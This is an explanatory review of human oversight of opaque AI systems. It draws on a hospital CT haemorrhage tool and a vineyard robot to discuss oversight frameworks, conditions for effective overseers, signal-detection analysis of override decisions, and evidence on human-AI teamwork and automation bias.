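# Human oversight of opaque AI systems: requirements, frameworks and practice in healthcare and agriculture

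## What is human oversight, and what makes an AI system opaque?

In human oversight of an AI system, people assigned by an organisation monitor the system in use and intervene before it does harm. Hospitals, employers, farms and public agencies rely on oversight because testing does not catch every fault. A system may encounter conditions that its developers never tested, and its accuracy may fall as conditions change from those reflected in its training data. Oversight is harder when the system is opaque, which means that the people who depend on it can see its inputs and outputs but have to judge the outputs without being able to follow how the system produced them.

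Two systems, one in healthcare and one in agriculture, show the range of the problem. The first analyses head CT scans for fresh bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a haemorrhage. Radiologists and emergency clinicians look at its flags together with the images and decide what to do, often under time pressure. The second is a driverless robot that mows or sprays between vineyard rows while a person supervises it from the edge of the field or from farther away. If it makes an error, it may damage vines, spray the wrong place or run into somebody.

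### Where oversight begins and ends

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims at "sufficiently mitigating risks" in the use of an AI system for a specific task. "Sufficiently" implies that some risk will remain. "Deliberate" means that somebody has been given the role, along with training and a place in the organisation. A walker who sees the vineyard robot veer off and shouts a warning may prevent an accident, but is not overseeing the robot. In their account, monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting the machine, escalating a case or having the model retrained. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, which a person's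 presence achieves only under demanding conditions.

Using a system and overseeing it are different activities, even when one person does both. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where people and the AI system do the job, from an oversight layer, where people monitor how the job is going and can change it. When they apply this scheme to the head CT tool, the radiologist who reads a scan with the tool's help belongs to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits those readings belongs to the oversight layer, as does a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, a change in the tool's accuracy over time. They also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient as exercising oversight, so the same person can work in both layers.

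Testing before release is a separate safeguard from human oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, accepts that oversight can start before deployment. But it focuses on supervising the running system, because a person can then still stop an output before it takes effect. The paper also warns organisations against relying on overseers to make up for a poorly tested product. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. The provider counted on oncologists to catch wrong recommendations, but many had neither the time nor enough understanding of the program to challenge it.

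The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg divides human involvement into design time, run time and inspection time, in a talk printed in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. Inspection includes reviewing last season's spraying records or re-examining a diagnosis after a patient complains. It may establish fault and improve the next version of the system, but it comes too late to help in the case being reviewed. She notes that oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has to take place while the system is in use.

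The safety officer who studies a month of results falls somewhere between the two. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs as they occur, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. Systemic oversight differs from an audit in that the system is still running and the overseer can have it changed. Real-time review is not always early enough either. The EDPS points out that a suspect whom a system wrongly picked out for arrest has already been arrested by the time a human assessment leads to release.

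### The people involved

An overseer is a person assigned to monitor the system and intervene. An operator runs the system during its task, and a user works with its outputs. EU law adds the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. An affected person bears the consequences, usually without having had a say in choosing the system. Writers use these terms differently. The EDPS paper calls the person who monitors an "operator", while in the AI Act that word covers providers, deployers, importers and several others.

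| Role | Head CT tool | Vineyard robot |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Often no separate person; the tool processes scans as they arrive | The person supervising the run |
| User | Radiologist or emergency clinician | Grower who plans work from the robot's records |
| Overseer | Senior radiologist, clinical safety officer, or the reading radiologist | Usually the operator |
| Provider | Company that sells the tool | Manufacturer |
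| Deployer | Hospital | Farm or contractor |
| Affected person | Patient | Field workers, passers-by, neighbours |

On a small farm, one person may deploy a robot, run it, use its records and be responsible for stopping it. In a hospital, these roles are divided among several people. The law permits both arrangements. According to Lauber-Rönsberg, overseers under the AI Act can be employees who use the system in their own work or outside parties. People who use a system privately have no duty to oversee it. For example, Langer and colleagues do not regard patients who talk to a mental health chatbot as oversight personnel.

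Motahhare Eslami, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes a wider view of oversight in the same seminar report. She says that users carry out "everyday oversight" when they investigate and publicise the failures of online platforms, and finds that they often uncover harms that formal audits miss. This work is valuable, but nobody assigned it to them and they generally cannot stop or correct the system, so it counts as public scrutiny rather than oversight in the narrower sense.

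### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three reasons why people cannot follow an algorithm. First, companies keep their code and data secret to protect a product from competitors or to stop people from gaming it. Second, reading code is a specialist skill that most people affected by software do not have. Third, learned models combine so many quantities, in ways no programmer specified, that the computation does not fit the steps of human reasoning. Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist at the Medical University of Graz, also gives this third reason in the Austrian Science Fund's *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, explaining that people do not code such models, which learn from huge amounts of data.

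A very small network is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose it receives two numbers, the brightness *L* of a patch on the left side of a head scan and the brightness *R* of the matching patch on the right, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Fresh blood looks bright on CT. Two intermediate units, *a* and *b*, each add up their inputs and a constant, and pass on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. A final step combines them:

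*a* = max(0, *L* + *R*)

*b* = max(0, *L* + *R* − 1)

score = *a* − 2*b*

The tool raises a flag when the score exceeds 0.5. The network has nine parameters, including the constants that are zero, and nothing about it is hidden.

Algebra shows that the score depends only on the total brightness, *L* + *R*. It equals the total when the total is at most 1, and 2 minus the total above that. This rule is hard to see from tests that use only fully dark and fully bright patches. If both patches are dark, the score is 0. If one is bright and the other dark, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the score is 1. If both are bright, *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and the score is 0. From these results, a radiologist would reasonably infer that the tool flags scans whose two sides differ, as they might with a bleed on one side. But when both patches are 0.5, the sides match and the score is still 1, its maximum, because *a* is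 1 and *b* is 0.

Another network, with *a* = max(0, *L* − *R*), *b* = max(0, *R* − *L*) and score = *a* + *b*, does respond to the difference between *L* and *R*. It gives the same scores as the original network on all four combinations of fully dark and fully bright patches, so someone who tested only those combinations could not distinguish the two networks. For two half-bright patches, it gives 0 and the original gives 1.

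Reading the parameters is of limited help. In the original network, the weight on *L* is 1 in both units, yet a brighter left patch counts for a flag while the total is below 1 and against it afterwards. The effect of a parameter therefore depends on the other parameters and on the scan. Even the full algebra gives only a rule, without a reason that a doctor could weigh, because nothing in the nine numbers shows why a total near 1 should be associated with bleeding. In a trained network, the parameters have the values they do because those values reduced errors on the training examples.

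With nine parameters, the algebra takes a minute. But each unit of this kind is either active, meaning it passes something on, or inactive, and every combination of active and inactive units has its own formula. A network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, so 300 units can have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Networks used to analyse scans are far larger. One can still write out the exact formula for a single image, but for a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels it is a sum of about 262,000 weighted brightness values, none of which represents blood, bone or swelling.

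The remedy depends on the source of the opacity. Disclosure removes secrecy for those who receive the information, and a provider can disclose to a regulator or a hospital without publishing anything. Teaching people removes the lack of technical knowledge, though it takes time and some farmers may reasonably choose not to learn programming. Neither removes the opacity that comes from scale. The engineers who trained the CT tool have every parameter and the relevant expertise, but they still face the same sum of 262,000 terms. A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by building a much simpler model. Otherwise, an overseer can still learn from records where a system tends to go wrong. This is useful, but it doesn't explain why the system gave a particular output for a particular patient.

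### From levels of automation to human in command

The question of how to divide control between a person and a machine predates learned networks. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. With one arm from the same MIT laboratory, the operator stored commands for unscrewing a nut, and the computer repeated the turns until the force on the arm showed that the nut had come free. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

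Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person works out what to do without help. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At level 10, the computer decides whether to act at all, and tells the person only if it is programmed to. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that they were never meant as guidance for designers, though many people took them that way.

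A single scale also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The head CT tool automates much of the analysis and leaves the treatment decision to a clinician. The vineyard robot automates all four stages as long as a run goes well.

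A coarser vocabulary has since become common, much of it through the debate over autonomous weapons. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), "human in the loop" currently means some degree of direct human involvement, "on the loop" means oversight of an otherwise automated process, and "off the loop" means that people are absent. Stricter definitions are more useful for oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision, as at Sheridan and Verplank's fifth level. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it, which is close to their sixth level.

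By these definitions, the vineyard robot has a human on the loop. The CT tool has a human in the loop for treatment, since a clinician must decide before anything happens to the patient. If the hospital also lets the tool reorder the queue of unread scans, it does so without approval, and a patient whose bleed it missed may wait longer. A system may also have a human on the loop in name only. Human Rights Watch (2013) grouped such weapons with fully autonomous ones when supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop.

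Both terms concern a system that somebody has already decided to use, while "human in command" covers the decision to use it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 statement from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions, called for people to control the technology itself and whether, when and how it is used. A grower who keeps the robot out of the vineyard while pickers are at work exercises this kind of command, as does a hospital board that declines to buy the CT tool.

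Two years later the three terms appeared together in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote for the European Commission. The guidelines list human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements and present the in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command approaches as ways to achieve it. The group's definitions differ a little from common usage because "on the loop" includes intervention during design and "in command" covers a system's wider economic and social effects. The group did not rank the three approaches, and it considered intervention in every decision cycle impossible or undesirable in many cases. It also held that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it requires.

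## What must be true for human oversight to work?

A hospital that assigns someone to oversee its CT tool must also decide what that person should achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly difficult standards of success, which they call handover, error detection and synergy.

Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the server behind the CT tool goes down, a radiologist reads the scans unaided. Error detection is harder because the tool may give a wrong answer while appearing to work normally. The overseer has to notice the error, decide whether to override it and have an effective way to do so. Synergy also requires the overseer to keep correct outputs, so that the person and system together perform better than either would alone.

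A person can detect most of a tool's errors without achieving synergy with it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the tool gives a wrong yes-or-no answer on 50 of 1,000 scans, and a radiologist working alone would be wrong on 80. Working with the tool, she corrects 35 of its 50 errors. If she also changes 20 correct answers to wrong ones, 35 errors remain (50 − 35 + 20), and the pair does better than either alone. If she changes 40, 55 errors remain, which is more than the tool would make alone, even though she caught 70% of its mistakes.

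Oversight is meant to reduce harm, however, and counting errors does not measure harm. If the 35 corrected errors were missed bleeds and the 40 spoiled answers were healthy scans that she sent for a second reading, accuracy has fallen but patients are probably safer. Oversight can therefore succeed as a safeguard without reaching synergy. Experiments are needed to find out how often people meet any of these standards.

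### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They reason that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if the person knows about the risk and the action, is able to carry the action out, and wants to. This gives four conditions:

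- Causal power is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, here the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation in which one has to decide. It includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on any of the available courses of action and to follow through.
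- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. An overseer should want to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users.

Competence is not a separate condition. Sterz and colleagues treat it as something that makes the others easier to meet.

Suppose the CT tool gives a low probability of haemorrhage for a scan with a small bleed and drafts a report calling the scan clear. A radiologist looks at the images, sees the bleed, corrects the report and phones the ward. She meets all four conditions, and if any one were missing, the patient could go untreated.

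If she lacks causal power, she can see the bleed and click a button to disagree, but the button only stores a comment and the emergency department acts on the draft. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a "pseudo-option" and give a broken stop button as another example. Delay can also remove causal power, as when the patient has gone home by the time she opens the scan. An intervention that is burdensome or embarrassing, such as waking a neurosurgeon, is still a real option.

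Now suppose the button works but her screen shows only the tool's probability and its draft. She has no evidence that could show the draft is wrong, so she lacks epistemic access. Access can also be partial. Gaube and colleagues list post-surgical changes among the conditions in which such tools perform poorly. A radiologist who has the images but doesn't know about this weakness may doubt her own reading when the tool's output differs.

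Self-control fails if an overseer in the twentieth hour of a shift signs the draft because she can no longer concentrate. Boredom can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues consider oversight ineffective if the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. An employer can therefore cause the failure by how it designs the job. Self-control overlaps with epistemic access, since a person who cannot concentrate also takes in less. But the two need different remedies, because more information on the screen will not help an exhausted overseer.

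Finally, she may be rested and well informed but lack fitting intentions. Her department ranks radiologists by speed and demands a written report for every override, so she lets doubtful drafts pass. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may accept outputs they should reject if they expect an override to be hard to explain. They also mention workers who override outputs to feel needed, and imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Giving such an overseer more power and knowledge would make the oversight worse.

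The four conditions are more useful for locating a failure than for predicting one. By definition, an overseer has enough knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. After any missed bleed, an investigator can therefore conclude that some condition was not sufficiently met, so no case could refute the definition. To predict failures with the conditions, a hospital has to check each one independently of the outcome, for instance by testing whether an override changes what the ward receives.

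Being able to prevent harm is also different from preventing it. An overseer who meets all four conditions prevents no harm in a month when the tool makes no mistakes. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) explain that her monitoring still matters because she would have stopped a defective output. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and able to do both, so as to reduce risks substantially. A careless overseer may also have a month without harm, so a short clean record is weak evidence of good oversight.

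### Is an effective overseer a morally responsible one?

Sterz and colleagues make a bolder claim, that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows from their definition of responsibility. On their account, a person is morally responsible for some aspect of the world exactly when she has causal power over it, sufficient knowledge and self-control:

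effective = causal power + epistemic access + self-control + fitting intentions

responsible = causal power + epistemic access + self-control

effective = responsible + fitting intentions

A well-meaning but ineffective overseer must therefore lack one of the three components of responsibility, so she is not morally responsible for the risk she failed to reduce. A hospital cannot make the radiologist with the useless button morally responsible by putting her name on a rota. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility may differ from theirs.

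The claim depends on that definition, which a familiar example from philosophy challenges. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes and still be responsible, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive later. Similarly, a radiologist who drinks before a night shift may sincerely want to find every bleed and still miss one. She is responsible and her intentions fit her role, but she is not an effective overseer.

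Sterz and colleagues could reply that she was responsible for drinking, because she had self-control then, but not for the reading. The equivalence then holds, but only for responsibility at the moment of acting. Many people would still blame her for the missed bleed as well as for the drinking.

Responsibility can also mean having to explain oneself, with or without blame. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and choose their own actions. Their example is a researcher whose agent handles her correspondence and sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She did not control that message and may not be at fault, but they hold that she must answer for it because she could have taken precautions earlier. Sterz and colleagues' formula does not cover this kind of responsibility.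 It works better as a rule for assigning oversight, under which nobody should be responsible for risks they had no means of understanding or affecting.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask when an autonomous system remains under human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it gained wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Their theory sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

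Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Testing for it means asking how the system would behave if those reasons or facts were different, an idea that comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. The CT tool, for example, would flag a scan if and only if it contained a bleed, across a wide range of patients and scanners. A program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies fails this test. It did well because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The nine-parameter network has a similar defect, which tests with only fully dark and fully bright patches do not reveal.

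A system can track some reasons and miss others. Baum and colleagues use a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, and distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. The vineyard robot might respond correctly to every reason to turn or slow down, but still spray on a windy afternoon, even though the grower has always meant to keep chemicals off the neighbour's land.

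Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system must respond to, which could be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator. Baum and colleagues discuss the objection that some reasons, such as the reason to prevent suffering, may apply to everybody, so responding to them does not put a system under any particular person's control. They answer that the relevant reasons are those people have because of their roles, such as a radiologist's duty to her own patients. They accept that this limits the theory to cases in which somebody has such a role.

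Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so it is outside meaningful human control. The same could happen with the CT tool if its engineers knew about a weakness and the radiologists did not.

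### Cases that separate the two accounts

Meaningful human control doesn't require good intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control because she understands what it does and it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. She is not an effective overseer by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, because she doesn't intend to reduce the risk. The same would be true of a hospital manager who makes the CT tool flag fewer scans to save money, knowing that it will miss more bleeds.

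Control is also possible without an overseer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a driverless vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under control if it had its own lane. Similarly, a grower who understands the mowing robot's limits might fence the vineyard, make sure it is empty and let the robot work overnight. This arrangement plausibly meets the tracking and tracing conditions, although nobody is watching the robot or could intervene while it works.

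The reverse case, in which someone meets all four conditions but tracing fails, is harder to construct. A technician who watches the CT tool overnight might meet the conditions because she knows its weaknesses, can suspend it, stays alert and wants patients to be safe. But her contract might have convinced her that only the manufacturer is responsible for harm. If nobody else in the chain both understands the tool and accepts responsibility for it, and her case is like that of the programmers who knew the weapon's limits, tracing fails. However, the condition's wording also allows for someone who is "in the position to understand" her responsibility. The technician arguably is, depending on how strictly one reads that phrase.

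The accounts differ because Sterz and colleagues assess a person, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess a whole arrangement of people, machines and rules. Baum and Laux see the theory of meaningful human control as complementing their own, more minimal definition of an overseer. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions address more directly whether an assigned person can prevent harm. Tracking is more useful earlier, when deciding whether the system responds to the right things well enough to be used at all.

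### Can an overseer know enough about an opaque system?

Opacity mainly threatens epistemic access. Overseers still have causal power over single outputs. For example, a radiologist can reject a report without knowing how the tool produced it. But the tool is harder to repair if the engineers cannot tell what it responds to. Opacity may also weaken an overseer's resolve, because an override is hard to justify when nobody can examine the basis of the output. Opacity also makes tracking harder to establish, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons.

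According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer may be ignorant of some aspects of the situation as long as she knows enough to do the job. They note that the EU's AI Act likewise requires an understanding of a system's relevant capacities and limitations, but not necessarily of every detail. She does need some way to tell a wrong output from a right one in time. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, which must be available to the overseer and which she must notice and interpret correctly. For the CT tool, the best cue is the scan. A radiologist who can see fresh blood on it has good grounds for overriding the tool, even if she knows nothing about its parameters.

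The radiologist would be in a much weaker position if the tool used the same scan to predict which patients will have a bleed within the next year, and no radiologist could see this in the images. She might know that the tool is right nine times out of ten and still have no grounds for rejecting any particular prediction. She could then do little to oversee the tool in real time, although a safety officer could compare its predictions with what had happened a year later. The vineyard robot's operator faces both situations, being able to see at once that the robot has left the row but not whether it has chosen the right dose for a disease that is not yet visible.

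An overseer can also lose her independent standard. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, perceives risk as the system represents it. She may still override its alerts, but her judgement is no longer a fully separate check on them.

A system's past performance can partly substitute for knowing how it works, as long as conditions stay similar. Suppose a CT tool meant to detect bleeds has instead learned to recognise the scanner that a hospital uses for emergency patients, who have more bleeds. Its record might look good until the hospital replaces the scanner. An overseer who reads the images could catch the resulting errors, but one who relies on the record would have no warning. Someone who knew what the tool responds to could have predicted the problem. Not knowing how a system works is therefore most tolerable where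 people can check each output by other means. Experiments are needed to show whether explanation methods can supply the missing knowledge elsewhere.

### How much is sufficient?

The four conditions use words such as "sufficient", "suitable" and "fitting", which set no threshold. A hospital could declare its overseers sufficiently informed, and a court would have no fixed standard against which to judge that claim. Sterz and colleagues say that the vagueness is intentional, because different uses require different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective if she is effective enough for the context, but they don't specify how much is enough.

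The usual reply is that the threshold depends on the risk. Baum and colleagues point out that Article 14(3) of the AI Act requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly expect a service robot in healthcare to respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop.

Risk could determine the minimum share of a system's errors that overseers must correct. If a system makes *E* errors and *T* uncorrected errors are tolerable, that share is 1 − *T*/*E*. Suppose the CT tool misses 20 bleeds in 1,000 scans and the hospital will tolerate 2. Its overseers must correct at least 90% of the misses. If a mowing robot leaves 20 patches of grass uncut and the grower will tolerate 15, correcting 25% is enough. An overseer who corrects half of the errors would meet the vineyard's threshold but fall far short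 of the hospital's. The threshold also depends on the system's accuracy. If the CT tool became less accurate and missed 40 bleeds, the hospital's threshold would rise to 95%.

This makes "sufficient" more precise, but only after somebody has chosen *T*. That choice is a judgement about which harms patients or neighbours should have to bear, and Baum and Laux observe that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". *E* is uncertain too, because unnoticed errors are not counted. Evidence about the overseers is also necessary. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, expect compliance tests to range from checklists to measurements of how well oversight works in a particular setting. A checklist can confirm that the radiologist has an override button, but it takes a measurement to find out what share of the tool's errors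 she corrects with it.

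## Can a person catch the errors of a system that is usually right?

An overseer who corrects most of a system's errors may still introduce more errors than she fixes, as in the example of the 1,000 scans. How likely this is depends partly on how often the system is wrong.

### Monitoring as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this problem with signal detection theory, which describes how people decide from uncertain evidence whether something, such as a disease, is present. Here, the overseer is trying to detect wrong outputs. The theory separates her sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error on the same evidence).

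Two rates are enough to estimate both:

- The hit rate, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides.
- The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that she overrides.

For example, the radiologist corrected 35 of the tool's 50 errors, a hit rate of 70%, and changed 20 of its 950 correct answers, a false-override rate of about 2%.

In the standard model, every output gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it looks, which the model treats as a number. For right outputs, these numbers follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong outputs, they follow the same curve shifted upwards by a distance *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures her sensitivity. She overrides whenever the number exceeds a threshold *c*, her response criterion. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on the standard normal curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it, so that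 *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is about −1.64. Then:

*z*(*f*) = −*c*

*z*(*h*) = *d′* − *c*

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Suppose an overseer catches half of the errors and overrides 5% of the correct outputs. Her *d′* is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64, and her criterion is also 1.64. If she lowers the criterion to 1 and her *d′* stays the same, she will catch 74% of the errors but override 16% of the correct outputs. A hospital that tracked only her hit rate would mistake her greater readiness to override for an improved ability to spot errors.

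### When an override helps

Suppose the system answers yes or no, so that an override flips the answer. If a share *e* of its outputs is wrong, the overseer corrects *e·h* of all outputs and spoils (1 − *e*)·*f* of them. Her effect on accuracy is the difference:

change in accuracy = *e·h* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

The overseer with *h* = 50% and *f* = 5% would have these effects on two tools, one of which is wrong ten times as often as the other:

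| Share of outputs wrong | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | +0.5 points |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 49.5 | −4.45 points |

She is equally skilled in both rows, but with the better tool she lowers accuracy from 99% to 94.55% because there are few errors to catch and nearly a thousand correct outputs she could wrongly change. To raise accuracy, her ratio of *h* to *f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*, the odds that an output is right. Her ratio of 10 exceeds the odds for the first tool (9) but not for the second (99).

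*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical tool that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If the diagnosis is a yes or no, a doctor who overrides the tool whenever she disagrees with it always ends up giving her own answer, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the same as without the tool.

The same calculation can account for how much harm different mistakes do. If correcting an error does *V* times as much good as spoiling a right output does harm, the overseer's good and harm balance when *V·e·h* = (1 − *e*)·*f*. For the tool that is wrong 1% of the time, *V* is 0.0495/0.005, or 9.9, so correcting an error must matter about ten times as much as spoiling a right output for the two to balance. The ratio could easily be that high when the mistakes are a missed bleed and an unnecessary second reading, but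 hardly when they are a missed patch of grass and a needless stop of the mower.

The ratio also depends on the direction of the override. She should need much less evidence to change "clear" to "bleed" than to change "bleed" to "clear", because the first mistake leads a colleague to look at a healthy scan, while the second may leave a patient untreated.

An overseer who knows *V* and *e* can choose a better criterion. She should override when *V* times the probability that the output is wrong exceeds the probability that it is right. With the two normal curves, this happens above

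*c* = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *e*)/(*V·e*)]/*d′*

For *d′* = 1.64, *e* = 1% and *V* = 1, the best criterion is about 3.6. The overseer would then catch 2% of the errors and override almost nothing, so if she cares only about accuracy, she should sign off on nearly everything. With *V* = 10, the best criterion is about 2.2. In 1,000 outputs, she would correct about 3 of the 10 errors and spoil 13 right outputs, which is much better than breaking even. She would still miss about 7 errors, and only greater sensitivity would let her catch more of them without spoiling more right outputs.

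The calculation leaves out some complications. When there are more than two possible answers, an override may replace one wrong answer with another. An override that asks for a second opinion does less damage than one that changes the report. The hit rate may also fall as a system improves, because developers are likely to remove the obvious errors first.

### What happens when people and AI work together

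Few organisations know their overseers' hit and false-override rates, but experiments provide indirect evidence by comparing people and AI working together with each working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for all three conditions. The review kept 74 of an initial 5,126 papers, covering 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a radiologist does with the CT tool.

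Hedges' *g* expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not reach synergy.

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better at the task alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did better, adding a person reduced performance (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. The AI was wrong on 27% of the pictures, so people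 must have corrected at least 63% of its errors to raise accuracy by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Human-AI combinations lost performance in decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They gained slightly in tasks that involved creating something (*g* = 0.19), but this gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

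The unfavourable case is often the relevant one for oversight, because organisations tend to buy systems that outperform their staff. Still, the average is a poor guide to any one hospital, because 97.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The experiments also measured outcomes such as accuracy, without weighing a missed bleed against a false alarm. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

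Newer evidence makes it less likely that this was the start of an improvement. In October 2026, the same team published a second synthesis, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the papers and extract the results, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations again did worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The team checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some extraction errors may remain. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, but this is a correlation, and other features of those experiments may explain it.

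Combining people and AI can work well when nobody has to decide whether to override the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different mistakes that cancelled out. People evidently know things that the models miss, but it is difficult for an overseer to tell whether the model has missed something in a particular case.

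### Why people miss errors

The best-known explanation is automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor treats a bleed that the CT tool reported by mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the tool did not flag. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may follow wrong advice because they overlook the cues that reveal an error or because they consider the system's judgement better than their own.

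*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical decision aids made wrong judgements 26% more likely. At that rate, doctors who would otherwise get 20 cases in 100 wrong would get about 25 wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment on spotting patients who were heading for an emergency. Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but performance collapsed when the predictions were badly wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people supervising an AI programming agent, who were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

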